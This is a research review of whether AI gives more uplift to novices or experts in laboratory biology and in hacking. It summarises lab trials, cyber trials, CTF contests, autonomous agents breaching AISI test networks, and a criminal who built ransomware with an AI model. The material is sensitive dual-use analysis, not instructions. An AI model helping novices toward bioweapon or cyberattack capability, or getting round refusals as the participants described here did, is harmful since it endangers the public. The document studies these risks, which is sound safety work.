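*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They worked on a three-day procedure with bacteria. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five used only the internet.

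On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Chemical tests confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what they could have done without that help.

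Romero-Severson and colleagues present this as a pilot and think the task was too easy to reveal much uplift. Most of the tasks in Active Site's trial were instead too hard.

The pilot is more useful as evidence of how AI can confuse novices. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but volunteers found its answers so long and detailed that reading them slowed their work. Someone familiar with the equipment would have known there was no such button and could have skimmed the long answers for the part they needed.

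### The case for tacit knowledge as a barrier

Some people saw the Active Site result as evidence that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Weak* tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but often haven't, such as a trick for getting an unreliable procedure to work. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill gained through practice. *Communal* tacit knowledge is spread across a group that has learned to work together, so no member has all of it.

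The best-known case that the need for this kind of knowledge is a serious barrier is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that besides money, materials and scientific information, programmes needed experienced people who could work together over long periods and pass on what they learned, and that secrecy made this harder.

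If she is right, improved written advice has limited value to a novice. AI can explain a technique, but the novice still has to practise it. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise argue that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main obstacle for untrained people in biology.

This argument is strongest for large and ambitious projects. State programmes were trying to build reliable weapons, which is much harder than completing a single laboratory procedure, so their difficulties are weaker evidence about smaller projects. Their scientists also had no AI to consult. A model trained on manuals, papers and forum discussions may have learned some of the weak tacit knowledge that a newcomer once needed a colleague to explain.

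In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control group learned to grow cells using only the internet. This is some evidence that hands-on skills don't always require a teacher. Hong and colleagues point out that it also challenges the common assumption that novices would struggle without a mentor.

Manual skill may also matter less as laboratories automate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. But someone still has to get access to a robot, set it up and notice when it fails.

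### The case that bad advice was the problem

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial to find out where people had gone wrong. They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse than the control group. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine and what general method to use. They could do this entirely at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

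Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting supplies. The original study counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several options, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified people by what they used in their last attempt.

| What happened on the DNA task | People with AI |
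|---|---|
| Never requested supplies | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable approach but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people used a workable approach, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. More people failed with an approach that couldn't have worked (31) than failed after choosing one that could (17). If 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 had succeeded, the success rate would have been about 21%, and manual skill would look like the main obstacle.

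If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, the total would have been about 25 instead of 12, or roughly a third of the AI group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable approach were likely to be more capable in the laboratory too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose badly might have failed at the laboratory work anyway.

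The reanalysis covered only the AI group, so it can't show that AI led people to make worse choices than they would have made with the internet alone. The control group may have chosen just as badly, and its final success rate was similar. The models also may not have caused every wrong choice, since a novice might leave out important details or misunderstand a correct answer. But the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice, so the trial was a poor test of what novices could do with good advice.

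Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in earlier models. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better. This should reduce experts' advantage in getting good answers, at least for problems people can solve at a computer.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. In the original trial, 17 people failed despite a workable approach, which suggests that some of the difficulty would remain. They may have lacked manual skill, received bad advice at a later stage or run out of time.

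A new trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving some novices a correct procedure written by an expert. If most of them still failed, better advice alone would not be enough. If they did much better than novices using AI, wrong or incomplete advice was probably a large part of the problem.

### Weeks for technique, years for judgement

Jia and colleagues argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years.

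They point out that US universities awarded more than 130,000 biology degrees in 2022 and that high-school students and amateurs also learn laboratory skills. Training material is widely available, and many procedures still work despite minor mistakes. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, so a lack of expert judgement would not necessarily stop someone.

There is fairly good evidence that novices can learn individual techniques quickly. But students usually have teachers, working equipment and classmates who can show them their mistakes, and a person working in secret may have none of these. After up to eight weeks in Active Site's laboratory, fewer than one in five people in either group had assembled the DNA, produced the virus or measured the RNA. Some participants may have had the necessary manual skill but failed because of bad advice. They also had only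 the last few weeks of the trial to work on measuring RNA.

The claim that basic skills are enough for misuse is harder to assess because Jia and colleagues base it on their own laboratory experience, about 60 years combined, rather than on a trial of whole projects. A person might learn every technique in a few weeks and still not know what to do when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason. How much protection the need for expert judgement provides would depend on how often experiments fail this way.

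AI's own judgement about laboratory work is still uneven. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but their decisions met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. Other decisions might have been reasonable too, so the score may somewhat understate the agents' judgement.

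The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. But Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could show that an agent had the knowledge it needed. An expert is much more likely than a novice to think of that hint, so the same agent could be considerably more useful to an expert on this kind of work, even if it has enough knowledge in principle to help a novice.

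Interpreting real experiments can be difficult too, because they produce ambiguous images and conflicting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduces a test that uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. Tests that use images chosen for scientific papers can leave out this difficulty.

### No laboratory trial with experts

As of December 2026, no published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts, so the laboratory evidence can't show whether novices or experts gain more, or how far AI closes the gap between them. The low success rates in the Active Site trial suggest, though, that most novices with mid-2025 models remained far below the level of trained staff.

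Two sources offer some indirect evidence about experts. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who worked in laboratories or in the field. Most used AI mainly at a computer, for planning, analysing data or writing, and rarely during physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found AI less helpful in the laboratory than elsewhere in research.

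Neither source compares similar scientists with and without AI. Help with planning could still improve experts' laboratory results, because they can carry out a better plan, while a novice might fail to execute the same one. This is a good reason to expect better advice to raise experts' success rate on difficult work by more percentage points than novices'.

Repeating the Active Site trial with experts would probably produce a ceiling effect, since they would find its tasks fairly basic. A better trial would give them difficult, unfamiliar tasks and measure time and failed attempts as well as success. To compare gains directly, it would also need to test novices and experts with and without AI, and include some tasks easy enough for novices to complete.

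Such trials are slow and expensive, though probably affordable for AI companies and governments. According to METR's Luca Righetti, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. Righetti recommends running large trials about twice a year and starting now to develop trials that can test experts.

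## Controlled hacking experiments across skill levels

In cybersecurity, unlike laboratory biology, researchers have run trials that give AI to people at two skill levels. Practice systems are easy to copy and legal to attack, and a computer can record how far each person got. The less skilled group gained more in all four trials described here, but much of the evidence is statistically weak, and none of the trials tested professional hackers using current models.

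### Help with getting started

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues ran the RAND trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. They randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on the hacking challenges, which included three full attack chains.

On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI and technical participants gained 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

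The trial was too small to show who gained more, and most of its estimates were not statistically significant. If all 157 people attempted the easiest chain and were in four equal groups of about 40, an 18-point gain would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a margin of nearly 30 points.

The speed figures were also not statistically significant, and they cover only people who finished. Some novices probably finished only because they had AI, and they were probably slower than those who would have finished without it. Including these slower novices makes AI's effect on speed look smaller, so a typical novice may have saved more time than the reported figure.

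Aguirre and colleagues distinguish "onboarding" uplift, which helps people get started, from "execution" uplift, which helps them throughout the attack. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both.

AI could produce this pattern by helping only with the first step. Suppose a chain has three steps, and people who get past the first complete each of the other two 80% of the time. If AI raises novices' success at the first step from 50% to 80%, their chance of finishing rises from 32% to 51%. If technical participants already pass the first step 90% of the time and AI raises that to 98%, their chance of finishing rises from 58% to 63%. Novices gain 19 points and technical participants gain 5. If people completed each later step only 20% of the time, the same help would raise novices' chance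 of finishing from 2% to about 3%, which would look much like the results on the harder chains.

Onboarding uplift would mostly increase the number of people who can carry out easy attacks. Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer. But the trial may overstate the value of extra motivation, because a volunteer who gets stuck early has little reason to continue, unlike someone determined to break into a system.

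The models' safeguards also led them to refuse at least one request from half of the participants with AI. Of those people, 40%, or a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. Models without safeguards might therefore have helped more. We can't tell whether the refusals held back novices or technical participants more. Novices may be worse at rephrasing a request, but technical participants may ask more specific questions, which models are more likely to refuse.

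The technical participants were not experts, although Sperisen and colleagues say some had a background in security. The trial is therefore evidence only about the gap between novices and technically capable amateurs.

### Understanding code as fast as an expert

*Decompiling the Synergy*, a study by Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, compared 24 novices with 24 experts at reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers do it to find flaws, and defenders do it to analyse malicious software.

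Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and the researchers chose at random which program came with AI. The AI features were part of a standard analysis tool and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two researchers scored participants' written explanations from 0 to 8, then divided each score by the minutes the participant spent to get a rate of understanding.

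AI raised the novices' average rate from about 0.04 to about 0.07 points a minute, a 98% increase before rounding. With AI, the novices' rate was not significantly different from the experts', whether or not the experts had AI. The experts' rate rose only slightly with AI, and the increase was not significant.

The novices' gain was statistically significant (P = 0.03), but its size is very uncertain. Basque and colleagues report an effect size of 0.38 but no confidence interval. This effect size appears to mean that a randomly chosen novice with AI would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen novice without it about 69% of the time. With 24 people in each group, a rough 95% range for that figure is just over 50% to about 85%.

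The evidence that novices matched experts is weaker. With only 24 people in each group, a moderate difference between them may not be statistically significant. To show that novices gained more, researchers also have to test the difference between the two gains directly, not just find that the novices' gain was significant and the experts' wasn't.

Novices also varied a lot, which the averages don't show. Five of the ten people with the highest rates on their AI-assisted program were novices, as were nine of the ten with the lowest. Some novices with AI kept up with the best experts, while others understood very little. The most successful novices matter more than the average one when we judge risk.

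The scoring probably favoured AI users. Three of the eight points on one program, and two on the other, were for naming standard, well-documented algorithms. The models named such code correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Measuring understanding as a rate also favours people who stop early. Someone who earns 2 points in ten minutes has twice the rate of someone who earns 6 points in an hour, but understands much less of the program.

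Participants also needed little skill to get answers from the AI, because they could right-click on a piece of code and choose a request the researchers had written. Only 75 of the 1,517 uses of AI were free-form chat, so novices might do worse with an ordinary chatbot. Prior experience of using AI for reverse engineering made no clear difference to how well participants did.

The novices reported an average of about two years' experience in reverse engineering, and the experts about six. Many people would not call someone with two years' experience a novice, so the study is better evidence about early-career analysts than about complete beginners, who might not understand the AI's explanations.

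### How AI misled people

AI seems to have changed where experts spent their time more than how quickly they understood the whole program. With AI, they spent much less time on four pieces of code that used standard algorithms, but much more on two custom-written pieces.

Three participants also reported a flaw that the AI had invented, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the code that supposedly contained it. But AI didn't make misunderstandings more common overall. Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained one, and half of those came from people working without AI.

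Participants who asked the AI to look for flaws tended to understand the program less well. The answers may have misled them, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, reports in a summary that experts were among those most affected by false leads. It argues that the time experts spend checking AI's answers often cancels out the time they save.

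Participants had to explain how someone could reach a protected file, but they couldn't run the program or test their ideas. An attacker would also have to choose a target, turn the flaw into a working attack and avoid being caught. A novice who does well at understanding the program could still fail at these other steps.

The ban on running the program may also have made AI less useful than it would be in practice. An attacker can often test whether a suspected flaw is real, and a flaw the AI invented would fail the test. As with programming exercises, this quick feedback should help novices most.

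### Two earlier trials, by Meta and Microsoft

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which covers Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3 models, includes an early comparison of experts and non-experts. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 technical staff without it. They spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B.

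With the model, non-experts completed 22% more stages of the attack and took about nine minutes less per stage, while experts completed 6% fewer stages and took just under two minutes less per stage. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. No non-expert finished every stage on either machine.

Meta randomised which machine people attacked first, but everyone used AI in the second hour, so AI's effect is mixed up with the effects of practice and tiredness. Beginners probably learn more from an hour's practice than professionals do, so practice alone could explain why non-experts improved and experts didn't. Wan and colleagues also mention that some people may have felt rushed in the second hour, and that some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to have the complete text.

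The largest trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), is about defence. It tested Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff on 149 novices and 147 professionals. Within each group, the researchers randomly chose who had the assistant. Participants investigated simulated attacks, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary of what happened.

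| Score out of 15 on the questions | Without AI | With AI | Point gain | Ratio gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 2.52 | 1.35 |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 0.67 | 1.07 |

Both gains were statistically significant. Novices with AI outscored professionals without it and nearly matched professionals with it. After adjusting for accuracy, AI saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%.

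But the two groups took part a few months apart, and their scores may not be fully comparable. Without AI, novices' summaries included 5.9 of 15 key facts and professionals' included 4.7. The professionals may have written shorter summaries or made less effort, or the grading may have changed. The comparison within each group is still sound because it doesn't depend on the other group's scores.

Edelman and colleagues warn that their tasks closely matched what the assistant could do. The participants knew which question to answer, whereas a security analyst has to work out what to investigate, so the trial may exaggerate how far AI closes the gap. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools.

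Meta was about to release its model to the public, so it would have preferred to find that AI gave attackers little help, while Microsoft was selling its assistant and would have preferred to find a large benefit. Because their interests were opposed, it is mildly reassuring that the less skilled group gained more in both trials.

### Why skilled people gained so little

| Study | Less skilled group | More skilled group | Gain for the less skilled | Gain for the more skilled |
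|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Technical people, some with a security background | 18 points on the easiest chain | 5 points |
| Basque and colleagues | About two years' experience | About six years' experience | 98% higher rate of understanding | Little or none |
| Wan and colleagues | Technical staff | Offensive security experts | 22% more stages completed | 6% fewer |
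| Edelman and colleagues | People with basic IT skills | Security professionals | 35% higher accuracy | 7% higher |

All four studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled participants. This seems to hold whether gains are measured in points or as ratios, because the less skilled started lower and gained more points. The agreement between the studies is more convincing than any one of them, but it isn't conclusive. If AI helped both groups equally, all four studies would still favour the less skilled by chance about one time in 16.

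If most technical participants finished RAND's easiest chain without AI, they may have gained little from AI there because they were already close to the maximum score. That doesn't explain the other results well. The experts in the reverse-engineering study averaged 4.8 points out of 8 across their two programs, and Microsoft's professionals scored about 9 out of 15 without AI, so both groups had plenty of room to improve. Meta's practice machines were officially rated easy, but one of its more experienced participants said the AI was "as bad as I am" at breaking into them.

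A second possibility is that the AI told skilled people things they already knew. There is good evidence for this on routine work. Expert reverse engineers got through standard algorithms faster with AI, and Microsoft's professionals saved almost as much time as novices did but gained much less accuracy. Such help makes experts faster but not capable of anything new. It could still increase the harm they do, since a professional who works a quarter faster can attack more targets.

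The models were probably too weak to help with the difficult parts. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 work without a person, every attempt to break into the target failed. In the reverse-engineering study, the models were worst at the tasks where experts most needed help, such as finding flaws and understanding long or unusual code. RAND's trial used newer chatbots, but hardly anyone finished the harder chains even with their help. By April 2026, AI agents could complete all of those chains in under an hour.

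If the experts gained little mainly because the models were weak, their results are a poor guide to what experts could do with current AI. METR's two trials with programmers are consistent with this, since experienced developers seemed to do better with later tools. But novices could also gain more from better models, so we can't tell from these results which group would gain more now.

Repeating these trials with current agents wouldn't answer that question, because novices and experts could both finish RAND's challenges by leaving the work to the agent. Researchers would need to set tasks that the agent can't complete alone and recruit professional hackers as well as novices.

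## Hacking competitions and AI agents that need little direction

Hacking competitions attract far more people than any controlled trial, and some now let teams enter with AI agents. But teams choose whether to use AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to their success. More recently, researchers have had agents attack practice systems with almost no human help, which tests more directly whether the user's skill still matters.

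### One contest, two headlines

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the training company Hack The Box, compares teams with and without AI agents in NeuroGrid, a contest the company ran in November 2025. NeuroGrid was a capture-the-flag contest, in which solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string. Over three days, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted the same 36 puzzles. People supervised the agents, so those teams' results reflect people and AI working together.

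| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

News outlets drew opposite lessons from these results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the solve-rate advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised speed, where elite teams had the larger advantage. Both could be right, since strong teams can solve many puzzles without AI and may use it mainly to solve them sooner.

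The solve-rate comparisons are ratios, so the best teams could still have gained more percentage points. For example, if AI raised the solve rate from 10% to 32% across all teams and from 50% to 85% among the best, the gains would be 22 and 35 points. In the real results by difficulty, human-only teams had a solve rate of 19.1% on the "very easy" puzzles and AI teams 42.6%. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 5.9% and 20.1%. AI teams' advantage was larger on the easy puzzles as a ratio, but larger on the very easy ones in percentage points.

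The speed figures, like those in RAND's trial, cover only people who succeeded, so AI looks slower if it helps some people succeed slowly who would otherwise have failed. This could partly explain why weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. IT Brief, which reported that figure, also says these weaker teams often got stuck in unproductive loops.

The accounts also differ on average speed. Help Net Security says AI teams were slightly slower overall, while Hack The Box says they were 43% faster, based on median times. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference if the first figure is a mean.

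### Who chose AI, and who ended up at the top

Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI in NeuroGrid, though it calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison. A team that connects an agent to a contest platform has shown some technical skill and commitment. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a puzzle solved none, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Some of those human-only teams may have looked at a puzzle or two and left.

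The AI teams' advantage shrinks from 3.2 times to about 1.7 times if teams with no solves are left out, with AI teams solving 27% of the puzzles and human-only teams 16%. The method of averaging also raises the headline figure. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each puzzle and then averaged the ratios, so a puzzle that very few human-only teams solved could have a large effect. Its other figures imply overall solve rates of about 20% for AI teams and 7% for human-only teams, which would make the advantage about 2.7 times.

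Ranking teams by their final results makes it even harder to tell who benefited. Suppose an AI group and a human-only group are each half novices and half experts, and that without AI the novices solve 5 puzzles and the experts 20. With AI, the novices solve 25, while the experts distrust the agent, ignore it and still solve 20. The top half of the AI group is then all novices. Comparing it with the top half of the human-only group would suggest that AI helped experts solve five more puzzles, although only the novices improved. Researchers can avoid this by ranking people on their results from before they had AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with customer support workers.

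The elite figures may also be based on very few teams. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% included only six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32, so the strongest people could still beat teams with agents in late 2025. But with 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams, the best human-only team would tend to beat the best AI team even if AI made no difference.

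Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and its report advises employers to train staff in security and in directing agents. The company would benefit from a finding that AI is powerful but works best for skilled people. That finding may be true, but the contest is weak evidence for it.

### A student contest where the top teams tied

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of results from picoCTF, a student hacking contest run by Carnegie Mellon University that drew more than 14,000 participants in 2026. From 2021 to 2025, teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. In 2026, teams in those ranks solved all the hard challenges, and the top 50 teams finished with the same score.

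Weaker participants improved too. Across all participants, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, more than double the share in 2025.

The gap between the strong teams and the whole field narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. The whole field's rate roughly tripled, a gain of about 12 points, while the strong teams' rate rose about 19 points, from 81% in 2025 to 100%. The strong teams might have gained more if the contest had included harder challenges. They also got faster, with 18% finishing everything within a day, which none had done in 2025.

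Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause, but they inferred this from the results without observing who used it. They also considered whether the challenges had become easier, answers had leaked or stronger competitors had entered. Leaks seem unlikely to explain the change, because the fastest teams solved new challenges within minutes of the opening. For the typical hard challenge, the first correct answer came after 5 minutes, down from about 40 the year before.

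Kearns and colleagues' argument that stronger entrants don't explain the results is less convincing. They point out that newcomers did much better while returning participants improved less. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning participants moved up in the rankings, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. But rankings are relative, so an influx of strong newcomers would push returning participants down. For the same reason, the fall to 41% is weak evidence that relying on AI stops people developing their own skills, which Kearns and colleagues raise as another possibility.

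Some entrants couldn't supervise their agents. Participants told the organisers that their agents had found made-up answers on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Some of these participants were contesting their disqualification and hadn't known where the answers came from. An experienced user might have noticed the problem or told the agent to check its answers. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a novice can fail even with an agent that does nearly all the work.

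*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student who worked on hacking puzzles with an agent for almost a year. The agent helped the student get started by providing an overview and a structure for the work, which resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. But the student had about six years of experience in IT work and co-wrote the paper, so we can learn little from the study about how an ordinary beginner would do.

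### Giving the agent RAND's challenges

In RAND's trial with human participants, almost nobody finished the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the AI costs for the whole set were less than $20.

The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process froze. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise could now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They add that some non-technical users may still find installation daunting, although a chatbot can help.

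However, RAND's researchers ran this test, and no novices took part. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could tell when the agent was stuck. A novice might describe the goal badly, stop the agent too soon or accept a false answer. One model also used progress that a different model had left behind, so not every attempt started from scratch.

The medical study by Bean and colleagues is a reason for caution, since people using chatbots did far worse than the same chatbots alone. But those chatbots got the patients' details only from the user, who often left something out. A hacking agent can examine the system directly, try something and see whether it worked. We should therefore expect a smaller gap between novices using an agent and the agent alone, at least on puzzles with a clear goal. Researchers could measure the gap by giving novices the same agent and the same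 goal, with no help from staff.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

RAND's challenges were much easier than breaking into a whole company network. The UK's AI Security Institute built a small, weakly defended network to test whether models could complete a simulated attack of 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and the institute found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, completed an average of 16 steps.

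By November, newer models could break into a much better-protected network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's hardest test so far, a network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

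GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be very high for a task like this. The larger uncertainty is how well the result carries over to other networks.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models would face more refusals. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. It had one of its usual protections turned off for technical reasons.

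These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often an attack on a real company would succeed. They matter less for judging whether the models needed expert guidance, because AISI gave the models only an objective. The models planned the attack, tested their ideas and built or repaired their own tools. But AISI's specialists wrote the objective, which was narrow and technical, and a novice might not know to ask for it.

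A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when the user supplies only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. But as Zorz notes, AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't show how novices and experts using them would compare.

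### Whether the agent can finish alone

Who gains more from an agent depends heavily on whether it can complete the task without help. The table gives hypothetical success rates for two tasks.

| | Novice without AI | Novice with agent | Expert without AI | Expert with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task the agent can usually finish alone | 2% | 85% | 60% | 95% |
| Task the agent can't finish alone | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

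On the first task, the novice gains 83 points and the expert 35, so the gap between them almost closes. On the second, only the expert gains, because the novice can't get the agent past the point where it fails. The same agent could therefore narrow the gap on most attacks and widen it on the hardest ones.

AI agents can complete a quickly growing range of attacks. The best model in April succeeded in fewer than a third of its attempts on a weakly defended network, while a model tested in November broke into a hardened one every time. If a better agent could finish the second task in the table on its own, novices would go from having no chance to nearly matching experts. A study that finds AI helps novices only a little can therefore be out of date within months.

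Trials in which people used chatbots are therefore weak evidence of what novices can do in hacking today. Those trials measured how well people could ask for advice, understand it and carry it out. To use the agent that solved RAND's challenges, a person would mainly have to install it and state a goal. RAND's original trial still shows what mid-2025 chatbots added, but a novice with an agent may be able to do more.

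Chatbot trials remain more relevant when people can't get an agent to do the work. A public model may refuse to attack a system but still answer general questions. Getting around refusals may also take skill, which would give experienced users an advantage that AISI's test removed. Refusals are less of an obstacle with freely downloadable models, because developers can't enforce safeguards on a copy running on someone else's computer. AISI found that the gap between these models and the leading ones had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. It warned that this finding doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in ability.

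### What an expert may still add

An expert might do better than a novice by finding problems that the agent can't solve and helping it past them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that these labels are only a rough guide to what an agent finds difficult. The results leave room for experts to contribute, but they don't show that an expert working with GPT-6 Astra could solve the elite challenges.

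Attackers also have to choose a target, but in RAND's and AISI's tests the researchers chose the system and the goal. An expert may know which organisation is vulnerable, which system matters most to it and what access would be worth having. A novice could ask the agent for suggestions, but might not notice if they were poor. The expert's advantage probably matters most when the attacker wants a particular result, since breaking into any badly protected company takes much less judgement.

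Staying hidden could matter even more. AISI's earlier networks had no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody responded to the attack in the Zero Energy test, so being careful had little benefit. Suppose an attack takes 40 actions, and each has a 2% chance of alerting defenders who then stop it. The attack would succeed about 45% of the time. If an expert could reduce the risk to 0.5% per action, it would succeed about 82% of the time. Tests on undefended practice networks count a completed noisy attack as a success, however likely a real security team would have been to catch it.

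The example also shows the limits of this advantage. A novice who attacks ten separate companies, each with a 45% chance of success, would on average break into four or five of them. Stealth would matter much more to someone who needs to get into one well-defended organisation, where a failed attempt may prompt the security team to close the way in.

Defenders may be a weaker obstacle than this suggests. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses.

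The claim that experts still add something in these areas is mostly an inference from what the tests left out. Agents may also learn to choose targets and avoid detection, or may already be better at it than the tests required. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. To find out who gains more, researchers would need to run the same agent on a defended practice network with a novice, with a professional hacker and with nobody directing it. They would also need to test a professional working without AI, to see how much the agent added.

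## What recorded misuse shows about attackers' skill

AI companies and security agencies have published accounts of how criminals and government hackers use AI. These cases involve real targets and motives, which trials and practice networks lack. They may show that unskilled people are now carrying out attacks that used to be beyond them, that existing attackers are doing more of the same, faster, or both. Many of the cases fit either explanation because nobody knows what the attackers could have done without AI.

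### Criminals who seemed to depend on AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case supporting the first reading. A seller based in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and advertised kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built the more complex parts, or fixed them when they failed, without AI. It reported no sales figures or victims, so we don't know how much harm the kits did. Unskilled criminals could already buy ransomware before AI, so the change may be in who can make and sell it.

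Relying on AI for a task is weak evidence that someone can't do it alone. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who also relied heavily on Claude to write malware but knew well how Windows works. Many experienced programmers now leave most of the coding to AI. To recognise a beginner, investigators need to find questions that a skilled person wouldn't ask.

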